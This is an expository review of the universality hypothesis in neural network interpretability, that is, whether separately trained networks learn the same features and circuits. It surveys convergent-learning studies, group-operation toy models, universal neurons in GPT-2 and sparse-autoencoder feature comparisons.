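# The Universality Hypothesis: Do Different Neural Networks Learn the Same Features and Circuits?

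## The claim in "Zoom In" and the convergent-learning work before it

The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that separately trained neural networks end up with the same internal parts. For example, two image classifiers that start from different random numbers, or that differ in design, would learn to detect many of the same things and compute them in much the same way. The hypothesis matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its parts. That work is slow, and if the parts don't recur, researchers have to start again with each new model instead of applying findings from one network to others.

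The usual statement of the hypothesis comes from *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI that the online journal Distill published in March 2020. The question is older, and the first experiments on it date from 2015.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of numbers, its weights, and adds up the results. In most of the networks discussed here, the neuron's output, called its activation, is this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them bit by bit until the network does its task well. A random seed fixes the random choices, so two runs that differ only in seed start from different weights. Most of the early evidence on universality concerns convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies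 one small set of weights at every position in an image.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. For a layer with 500 neurons, this space has 500 axes, one per neuron, and each image corresponds to one point in it. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons. Sometimes it lies along one axis, so a single neuron represents the feature. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a computation. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that the essay examines most closely, one circuit detects cars by combining earlier features for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

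Many neurons don't correspond to a single feature. InceptionV1 contains one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that single connection represents 25 pairs of meanings.

The essay's explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can still distinguish them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explains that an n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions,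 but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features stored along almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other somewhat. Superposition also complicates any test of universality, because two networks might spread the same feature over their neurons differently, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison would then miss it.

### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* makes three claims: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

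Olah and his co-authors described all three claims as deliberately speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims: that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both an entity in its own right and a building block of the organism. His third claim, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was badly wrong. "Zoom In" argued that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong. It also acknowledged that earlier work had studied universality under the name "convergent learning".

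### Convergent learning

That name comes from *Convergent Learning* (2015), by Li, Yosinski and colleagues. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), a paper on comparing networks, describes it as probably the first direct study of whether independently trained networks learn the same representations. Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four followed the design of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, and differed only in random seed. They performed almost identically, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, but this left open whether they had also learned the same representations.

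Comparing the first unit of one network with the first unit of another would tell nobody anything, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffle the units, move their outgoing weights along with them, and the network computes exactly the same function. So the team looked for the reordering that would best line two networks up. They ran ImageNet's validation images through both and calculated the activation correlation between every pair of units x and y in the same layer:

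r = E[(x − μx)(y − μy)] / (σx σy)

Here E is the average over images and positions, μ is a unit's mean activation, and σ is its standard deviation. A value of 1 means the two units' activations have a perfect positive linear relationship.

Li and colleagues then paired units in two ways. Under the looser rule, each unit in one network was matched with its most correlated unit in the other, even if that unit already had a partner. Under the stricter rule, each unit could be used only once, and an algorithm chose the pairing with the highest total correlation. For most first-layer units, both rules chose the same partner, which suggests that these units have one-to-one counterparts. Where the rules disagreed, the stricter rule's match often had a much lower correlation. Li and colleagues guessed that networks use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network uses six filters to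 represent faces and the other uses five, for example, the sixth filter gets a largely unrelated partner.

Many units had no good match under either rule. The table shows the figures for one pair of networks and the results of a second experiment on sparse prediction.

| Convolutional layer | Units in layer | Share with no match above 0.5 | Average units needed to predict one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
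| 1 | 96 | 17% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | prediction poor |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | prediction poor |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | prediction poor |

A correlation of 0.5 is a low threshold, since a unit at that level accounts for only a quarter of the variance in its partner. In the fourth layer, more than nine in ten units fell below it. The choice of correlation as the measure doesn't seem to explain this result. When the team repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

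When a unit in one network has no match in the other, the networks may have learned different things, or they may have learned the same thing and divided it among their units differently. The sparse-prediction experiment was meant to distinguish these possibilities. For each unit in one network, the team fitted a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first two layers, a handful of units was enough, with a modest loss of accuracy. In the third, fourth and fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the team wrote that they did not fully understand why. The experiment therefore doesn't show which explanation is right for these layers, which also had the fewest matches.

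The convergent-learning work concluded that only some features recur reliably across networks. Small groups of units span subspaces that the networks share, but the basis vectors within those subspaces differ, much as two maps of the same field might use grids set at different angles.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, proposed a formal test in which two groups of neurons match if each neuron in either group is, within a tolerance, a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. They found almost no matches in most convolutional layers of the networks they tested, and asked whether the networks really were different or the measure was a bad one. Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argued that the measure was at fault, using a tiny hand-built example in which two networks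 have identical outputs and structurally equivalent hidden layers but score zero.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a replacement for older measures based on canonical correlation. CKA measures how similar each pair of images is in each network's activations, then compares these similarities between the two networks. They tested it by trying to match each layer of one network to the corresponding layer in a copy with a different seed. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the older measures managed about 15% at best. This is good evidence that whole layers resemble each other, but much weaker evidence that individual features do. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change its CKA score, so two layers can score perfectly without a single neuron in common.

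In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025), Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla tested more directly whether networks share axes as well as subspaces. They matched units one-to-one between convolutional networks that differed in seed, then rotated one network's axes at random and matched again. The rotation should make no difference if the networks share only subspaces, but it nearly always lowered the scores. In VGG19, for example, layer scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.80 before rotation and from 0.17 to 0.56 after. Individual neurons in convolutional networks thus line up better than the 2015 conclusion suggests. In vision transformers, a newer design, the rotation changed nothing, so the structure they share does not favor single neurons.

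Polysemanticity may account for part of the mismatch. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that, across four networks trained on ImageNet, units that respond to one clear thing are more likely to have a closely correlated counterpart in another network. We would expect this if networks learn the same features but combine them differently within units, though this correlation can't establish that they do.

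### Why correlation was not enough

Olah and colleagues called the convergent-learning results "highly suggestive" but noted that two neurons can correlate without detecting the same feature. Suppose one network has a neuron for fur texture and another has a sophisticated detector of dog bodies. The two neurons will correlate strongly over photographs of dogs, which contain both fur and bodies, but a picture of a fur coat would activate only the fur neuron. Someone who already doubts that neurons detect meaningful things has no reason to be persuaded by a high correlation.

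The essay therefore proposed a two-stage test. Researchers would first characterize a feature carefully in many models and show that the same feature forms in each, not just a correlated one. They would then find such features across several layers of several models and show that the same weight structure connects them.

For the first stage, the essay's treatment of curve detectors in InceptionV1 shows how much work "characterize" involves. It gives seven lines of evidence:

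- Images optimized to excite the neuron show curves.
- The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial curves excite it only near that angle.
- When the image rotates, the neuron falls silent and the detector for the next angle takes over.
- The incoming weights spell out a method for detecting curves.
- Later neurons use the output to build circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
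- Weights that a person sets by hand, following this account, largely reproduce the neuron's behavior.

The same example provides a pattern of weights to look for in the second stage. A curve detector in InceptionV1 receives positive weights from simpler, earlier curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of opposing orientation. Finding the same pattern in other models would be evidence for a universal curve circuit.

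"Zoom In" called its own evidence "anecdotal" in 2020, and that evidence fell well short of the test the essay had set. The essay shows two families of features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry texture on the other, and they seem to help find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The essay also reports similar low-level features in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks that the researchers trained from scratch.

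High-low frequency detectors are the more interesting case because nobody was looking for them. A researcher who expects curve detectors may be too quick to see them, but this is less of a concern with an unexpected feature. The evidence is still limited, because both families are found in early layers, all the models are convolutional networks trained on photographs, and the comparison covers features but not weights. "Zoom In" suggests that the hypothesis is "likely true" but says more work is needed to show whether these low-level features are the exception or the rule.

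### What hangs on the answer

"Zoom In" uses an analogy with biology to explain why universality matters. If every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins, it might make little sense to study cells in general, and biologists might study only the few species that matter most. Similarly, if universality holds in the strongest sense, interpretability researchers could build what the essay calls a "periodic table of visual features" and look up its entries in each new model. If universality is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stop changing every year. The essay also allows for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer between models and others don't.

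"Zoom In" said that it would not be "completely fatal" to circuits research if its third claim, universality, were false, because researchers can take a single network apart whether or not its parts recur elsewhere. It would, however, change which networks were worth the effort. The paper also said that finding a feature first in artificial networks and only afterwards in brains would be extremely strong support for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

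### Strong and weak universality

"Analogous" is imprecise. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), which studies small networks trained on group operations, distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the claim. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles, or a common family of solutions, but that which solution in the family a given model learns is somewhat arbitrary.

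If the strong form holds, a researcher who has analyzed one network has largely done the work for similar networks too. If only the weak form holds, the analysis shows what kind of solution to expect, but the researcher must still check which version a given network has. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a periodic table of universal features may still exist in that case, even if no single network contains all of them. They argue that if neither form holds, the field should move away from small models and toward automated methods that can work directly on the large models people care about.

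The difficulty of a universality test depends on how the models differ. They can differ in seed, architecture, size, training data or task, and a study may vary only one of these. Li and colleagues varied the seed. The examples in *Zoom In* vary the architecture and, with Places365, the data and the task. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks are more similar to one another, and that networks trained on two different sets of small photographs are similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. The images used for the comparison can also affect the result. When Kapoor and colleagues tested their networks on 17 sets of images unlike the training data, early layers stayed aligned but deeper layers became less aligned.

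Changing only the random seed is the easiest of these tests for universality to pass. If two networks that differ only in their seed learn different features, strong universality is false for that task. The 2015 convergent-learning work found units in one network that had no match in another. If each unit were a feature, this would show that strong universality is false for image classifiers, but because of superposition, many units probably aren't features. One way to avoid this problem is to choose a task whose possible solutions mathematicians can list in advance.

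## Small networks trained on group operations

Group operations, which combine two elements into a third, are useful for testing universality because mathematicians already know the candidate features. Researchers can inspect each trained network to see which ones it learned. Chughtai and colleagues did this, and other teams have since analyzed the same kind of network and disagreed about what it learned. All of these are toy networks, and the main example has 128 hidden neurons and solves a problem with only 14,400 possible inputs.

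### Groups, representations and characters

The tasks all involve groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, a and b, into an element of the set, written ab. One element must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, every element must have an inverse that undoes it, and (ab)c must equal a(bc). The numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, where counting returns to 0 after 4, so 2 + 4 = 1. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, S5, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives a and b and has to output ab.

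A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For addition modulo 5, the number k can become a rotation of the plane by k fifths of a full turn. A rotation by two fifths followed by one of four fifths ends up one fifth past the starting point, just as 2 + 4 = 1 modulo 5. Rotating by 2k fifths also works, and these two representations have frequencies 1 and 2. Both are irreducible, because their matrices don't split into smaller independent blocks. The only other irreducible representation of addition modulo 5 over the real numbers is the trivial one, which assigns the number 1 to everything. S5 has six irreducible representations besides the trivial one.

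The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. A rotation by an angle θ has trace 2cos θ, which is largest when θ is zero and the matrix moves nothing.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use these facts to combine elements in three steps, where ρ stands for a representation:

1. Map a and b to the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
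3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity element, so its matrix is the identity matrix and has the largest possible trace. The algorithm generalizes an earlier finding by Nanda and colleagues that a network trained on addition modulo 113 relies on sines and cosines.

For addition modulo 5 with a = 2 and b = 4, frequency 1 gives each possible answer c the score 2cos(2π(6 − c)/5), and frequency 2 gives it the score 2cos(4π(6 − c)/5).

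| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | −1.618 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.618 | −1.618 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.618 | 0.618 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.618 | 0.618 | −1 |

Either frequency alone is enough to identify the correct answer, 1. If one network learns frequency 1 and another learns frequency 2, they run the same algorithm but share no features. Using both frequencies makes the answer more reliable, because the scores for wrong answers partly cancel while the scores for the correct answer add up.

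### The same algorithm with different representations

Chughtai and colleagues began with one network trained on S5. It had learned two representations. The "sign" representation assigns +1 or −1 to a rearrangement depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Of the 128 hidden neurons, seven dealt only with sign, 119 only with standard, and two never fired. Traces from these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores.

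The team also tested whether the network needed the product matrix, ρ(ab). They deleted the part of the hidden layer's activity that corresponds to this matrix in the standard representation. The loss, a measure of error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting the parts that correspond to ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately made no difference.

They then repeated the analysis on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the rearrangements of five and of six objects, and the even rearrangements of five objects. For each group they trained two kinds of network, a plain one with a single hidden layer and a transformer (the design behind most language models), using four random seeds for each kind. By their analysis, every network used the three-step algorithm.

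The features were much less consistent. Across 50 plain S5 networks that differed only in seed, sign and standard were the most common representations. Two five-dimensional representations and "sign-standard" (a four-dimensional relative of standard) appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. They also learned them in different orders, although sign usually came first. Transformers learned fewer representations than plain networks, despite having more parameters.

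Chughtai and colleagues took this as support for weak universality and evidence against strong universality. The evidence against strong universality is hard to dispute, because changing only the random seed changed the features. But the support for weak universality depends on whether they had identified the shared algorithm correctly, and other researchers soon questioned that.

### Matrices or cosets

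In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same network architecture but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of rearrangements of six objects, and found that the neurons were organized around cosets.

The 24 rearrangements in S5 that put the first object in second place are an example of a coset. The 24 that leave it in first place form a smaller group inside S5, called a subgroup, and following each of those with a swap of the first and second places produces the coset. Five such cosets, one for each place the first object can go, divide up all 120 rearrangements.

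According to Stander and colleagues, a neuron adds a number that depends only on the coset of a to a number that depends only on the coset of b. Training tunes these numbers to cancel when ab belongs to one particular coset, such as the rearrangements that send object 1 to place 5. If the neuron fires, ab is not in that coset. With 25 kinds of neuron, one for each pairing of an object with a place, the network can identify any rearrangement by elimination, without multiplying matrices.

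To measure this, the team scored each neuron by how much its input varied within cosets relative to how much it varied overall. Over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup. Most scored far lower, which matters because a score just below 1 would show only loose concentration. In the median S5 network, 104 of the 128 neurons scored under 0.00001, and deleting the other 24 left the accuracy at 100%. The team could not find the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had described, except for the sign representation, where it amounts to multiplying +1s and −1s. They also showed that the output scores would resemble traces anyway, because the number of cosets that ab and c share correlates with the characters.

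Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, argued that both teams had found part of the networks' real structure. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the multiplication step as a black box. Stander and colleagues had shown that neurons respond to cosets, but many sets of weights fit that description, including some that would produce wrong answers.

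This account adds a small set of points that the matrices permute. For the standard representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each of the 120 matrices permutes them just as an element of S5 permutes five objects. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points. Each of these neurons uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Its inputs are also constant on cosets, because they depend only on where a permutation sends a point, and the permutations that send it to the same place form a coset.

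Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into computer programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. With a good explanation, the program should guarantee high accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input. On 100 S5 networks, the program based on their own explanation took an average of 0.75 seconds, against 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee for any network from the earlier explanations. They caution that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the program's assumptions may be needlessly pessimistic.

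Wu and colleagues were also skeptical of one kind of evidence for the coset account. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in targeted ways, such as flipping the sign of one input's contribution, and had seen accuracy change as they predicted. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that could not have been using the coset method and got similar results.

Wu and colleagues' own explanation is also incomplete, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. For about half of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was zero, and inspection showed that many of these did depart from the explanation. Some had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. All 100 networks have neurons that use one representation each and concentrate on cosets, so weak universality holds for those two properties.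 But the random seed seems to affect how the neurons work together as well as which representations they use.

### Which representations training selects

Some of the variation in which representations networks learn now looks less arbitrary. The standard and sign-standard representations of S5 both use 4 × 4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues calculated that sign-standard performs better for weights of a given total size, yet their networks learned standard more often. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons each representation needs. The smallest set of points for standard has five members, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The smallest set for sign-standard has ten, so its circuit needs 10² = 100 neurons, most of a 128-neuron layer. Across the six representations of S5, how often networks learn each one tracks the size of its smallest set of points, not the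 dimension of its matrices. The random seed still determines which representations a given network learns, but some are more likely than others, and the odds are partly predictable.

Other researchers have tried to derive the choice from the training process. In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2024), Morwani and colleagues studied the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. In the modulo-5 example, adding the two frequencies gives a margin of 5, whereas doubling the scores from one frequency gives only 2.76. For addition modulo n in networks with one hidden layer, the solution with the largest possible margin uses all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. If training always reached that solution, every network would have the same features and strong universality would hold.

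McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that networks with one hidden layer learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies when each number has its own input unit. Networks with a second hidden layer, or with a trainable table that first converts each number into a list of values, learned far fewer. Earlier studies with such tables had found between three and seven. The researchers don't know why these additions reduce the number of frequencies, but the result means that a modest design change can determine whether two networks that differ only in seed learn the same features.

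In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network whose neurons square their input. They trained it on the complete table of answers, using an approximation to the loss that is accurate while the outputs are small. They proved that each neuron almost surely ends up with one irreducible representation, along with its mirror image where the two differ. In groups where order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, each neuron ends up with the representation that was strongest in it at the start, and every representation is equally likely to be the strongest. Chughtai and colleagues had speculated that it might be possible to predict what a network would learn from its starting weights, and the proof confirms this for the simplified case.

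In a network with 1,024 neurons trained on addition modulo 15, He and colleagues found that the neurons spread almost evenly over all the frequencies. Which frequency a neuron learns depends on its random starting weights, but two networks this wide would contain much the same mix of features. Narrow networks have fewer neurons to cover the frequencies, so their mix depends more on chance.

The theory doesn't yet explain the S5 results. Networks trained by He and colleagues learned higher-dimensional representations more often, because random starting weights tend to contain more of them. But Chughtai and colleagues never saw the largest representation of S5 in 50 attempts. The two setups differ in activation function, training data and width, and nobody has shown which difference is responsible. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks mathematicians the general question of which algorithm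 training selects from the many that fit the training data.

### Clocks, pizzas and levels of description

Researchers also dispute whether networks learn the same circuit for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers trained on this task could learn two different circuits. Both represent a and b as points on a circle. The "clock" circuit adds their angles to get a point on the circle that encodes a + b. The "pizza" circuit takes the midpoint between them. This midpoint lies on a line through the center whose direction depends on a + b, but its distance from the center depends on how far apart a and b are.

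Relying on that distance is a weakness because the signal fades as the midpoint nears the center. For 2 and 4 modulo 5, the midpoint is only 0.31 of the way out to the circle at frequency 1, but 0.81 at frequency 2. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that some give a strong signal where others are weak. Zhong and colleagues could steer a network toward one circuit or the other by changing its attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between inputs. They also found both circuits inside a single network. These results looked like a counterexample even to weak universality, since the method of computation differed even though the task and features were the same.

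McCracken and colleagues responded with a more abstract description of the networks, modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, and only one number below 91 belongs to both. They argue that networks do something similar with *approximate* cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such set, and the overlap between the sets identifies it. On this account, clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

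The team proved that a random selection of frequencies will usually separate the right answer from all the wrong ones if the number of frequencies grows in proportion to log n. When they trained clocks, pizzas and plain networks on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, as the account predicts. Networks that learn all n/2 frequencies are an exception.

The claim about approximate cosets is less informative. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron whose response follows a sine wave satisfies their theorem, because they defined approximate cosets broadly enough to ensure it. They had already found that the neurons follow sine waves, so the new description adds little about any particular neuron. They conjecture that coset circuits, exact or approximate, will appear in networks trained on any group, but they tested only modular addition and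 relied on Stander and colleagues' work for rearrangements.

An overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), later made a more concrete case in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined groups of neurons that share a frequency in a clock network and a pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the first hidden layer's inputs, and the points formed the filled disc that the pizza account predicts. Hundreds of networks newly trained on addition modulo 59 showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these architectures. If they are right, this counterexample to universality rested on a misreading of the clock networks and can be removed without changing the level of description.

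Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues needed a broader description to cover another architecture. A plain network that receives a and b side by side, instead of added together, forms a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which takes four dimensions to capture. They count this as the same family of solutions because flattening the torus in a particular way produces the disc.

McCracken and colleagues observe that researchers rarely say at what level of abstraction they expect networks to be alike. A sufficiently general description will fit any set of networks that solve the same task. For example, all of these networks "add numbers modulo 59", which is true but useless to an interpretability researcher. A universality claim is better judged by how much it predicts about a network that nobody has examined yet. By that measure, the abstract algorithm supports weak universality, since it predicts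 wave-like neurons and, for most designs, roughly how many frequencies to expect. It doesn't support strong universality, because it doesn't predict which frequencies a network will have. For addition modulo 59, a researcher can find them by checking 29 possibilities, but no such list exists for a network trained on photographs or text.

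## Features compared across trained networks

Researchers have to find the features in each network before they can compare them, and the result depends on the method they use. The simplest method treats every neuron as a feature, as Li and colleagues did in 2015. Later studies mostly use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network meant to undo superposition. Most of these studies examine language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token.

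### Single neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed for neurons that respond to the same inputs. For each neuron in one model, they calculated how strongly its activations correlated with those of every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens of text, and kept the best match from each model.

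When a neuron has tens of thousands of possible matches, the best one will correlate with it somewhat by chance. The team therefore repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons at random, which is roughly equivalent to rotating the layer's axes. They counted a neuron as universal if the correlations with its best matches exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the universality threshold. The share was nearly the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, but it was 4.16% in the smaller GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines where to set the threshold, and they leave open whether the share falls as models grow.

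The neurons that passed are unusually easy to interpret. Most fire rarely and strongly, as a neuron with a single meaning would. In the largest family, each neuron responds to one particular word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a universal neuron that responds to that letter. Other neurons track whether the previous token contained a comma, the current token's position in the text, or whether the passage is about medicine.

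In the later layers, almost all the universal neurons directly raise or lower the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. In all five copies of GPT2-medium, neurons that raise probabilities become more common after the halfway point, but neurons that lower probabilities outnumber them near the end. Larger Pythia models show a similar pattern. Most neurons have no counterpart in another copy, but the layers perform their functions in the same order across copies, which fits weak universality better than strong.

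Image classifiers don't converge on the same neurons. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether the one-to-one match between two networks' neurons improves as the networks get wider. The match hardly changed, even at 32 times the original width. Except at the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones with random weights.

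Networks can't use just any set of axes. When Brown and colleagues randomly rotated a layer, froze it and retrained the layers after it, accuracy fell sharply. Many sets of axes work, and which one a network uses seems to depend partly on its early layers. When two networks shared two frozen early blocks, their later neurons matched much better.

Superposition makes all these counts weak evidence against shared features. Suppose one network has a neuron for a single feature, while another has a neuron that adds up that feature and four others. If the five features vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the two neurons is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Both networks represent the feature, but a search for correlations above 0.5 would miss it. The 1% to 5% that Gurnee and colleagues found is therefore an estimate of how often a shared feature lines up with a single neuron,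 and the number of shared features could be much larger.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. It does so in three steps:

1. An encoder multiplies the layer's activations, h, by a matrix of weights to give every feature in the dictionary a score.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. In the common "TopK" design, only the k highest scores survive. Older designs add a penalty during training that pushes scores toward zero.
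3. A decoder multiplies each surviving score, zᵢ, by that feature's direction, dᵢ, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction of the original activations.

The reconstruction is ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b, where b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and leaves the language model unchanged.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) used dictionary learning to decompose 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. It also compared dictionaries from two one-layer models and found features in one whose activations correlated with those of features in the other. This was a fairer test of universality than matching neurons, but it covered only very small models and compared features one at a time.

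### Dictionaries from different models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked more broadly whether two models might arrange their features in the same way even if the features differ. For example, "rage" might be as close to "grief" in one model as in the other. They compared eight pairs of models, including Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Google's Gemma-2-2B with the larger Gemma-2-9B.

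The researchers paired each feature in one dictionary with its most correlated feature in the other, then compared the decoder directions of the paired features using two measures that ignore rotation. SVCCA finds the combinations of directions in each space that correlate best and averages their correlations. RSA computes the distances between all pairs of features within each model and measures how similarly the two models rank those distances. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the comparison with randomly shuffled pairs.

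Middle layers of the two Gemma-2 models scored 0.70 on SVCCA, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and 0.195 on RSA, against 0.0004. Emotion-related features in the two Pythia models scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 when shuffled. Results for other topics were less consistent. Features for countries matched well between the Pythia models but not significantly between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B.

These scores cover only the feature pairs left after filtering, typically about 20%. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. The models they compared with each other are also closely related and split text into tokens in the same way. The study is good evidence that related models share part of their feature geometry. Lan and colleagues describe the features as "weakly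 universal" and report that a notable fraction belong to only one dictionary.

*Towards Universality* (2024) extended this kind of matching to a transformer and Mamba, a model with a different architecture. However, matching dictionaries after training tends to leave most features unpaired, and it is unclear whether the models or the dictionaries cause this.

### Dictionaries from the same model

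In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries on the same activations from a single model, in the same order, changing only the dictionary's random seed. They paired features one-to-one to maximize the total cosine similarity across pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if matching on encoder weights and matching on decoder weights both gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

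Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta. With nine dictionaries of the same Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these were interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviations in US Supreme Court citations. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of just 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary usefully divides up a model's activations but is not a complete list of the features the model uses.

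A comparison of features between models needs a comparison within each model as its baseline. If two dictionaries trained on the same model share 30% of their features, finding that dictionaries from two different models also share 30% is no evidence that the models differ.

Several groups have replied that the disagreement is smaller or less important than it looks. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached an average similarity score of 0.80 between paired features in carefully designed TopK dictionaries. The 30% is a share of features, not a similarity score, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other.

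Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Deleting some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to things like punctuation and word fragments.

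The unstable features didn't recur individually across runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. The directions within it differed from one dictionary to the next. Li and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in neurons in 2015.

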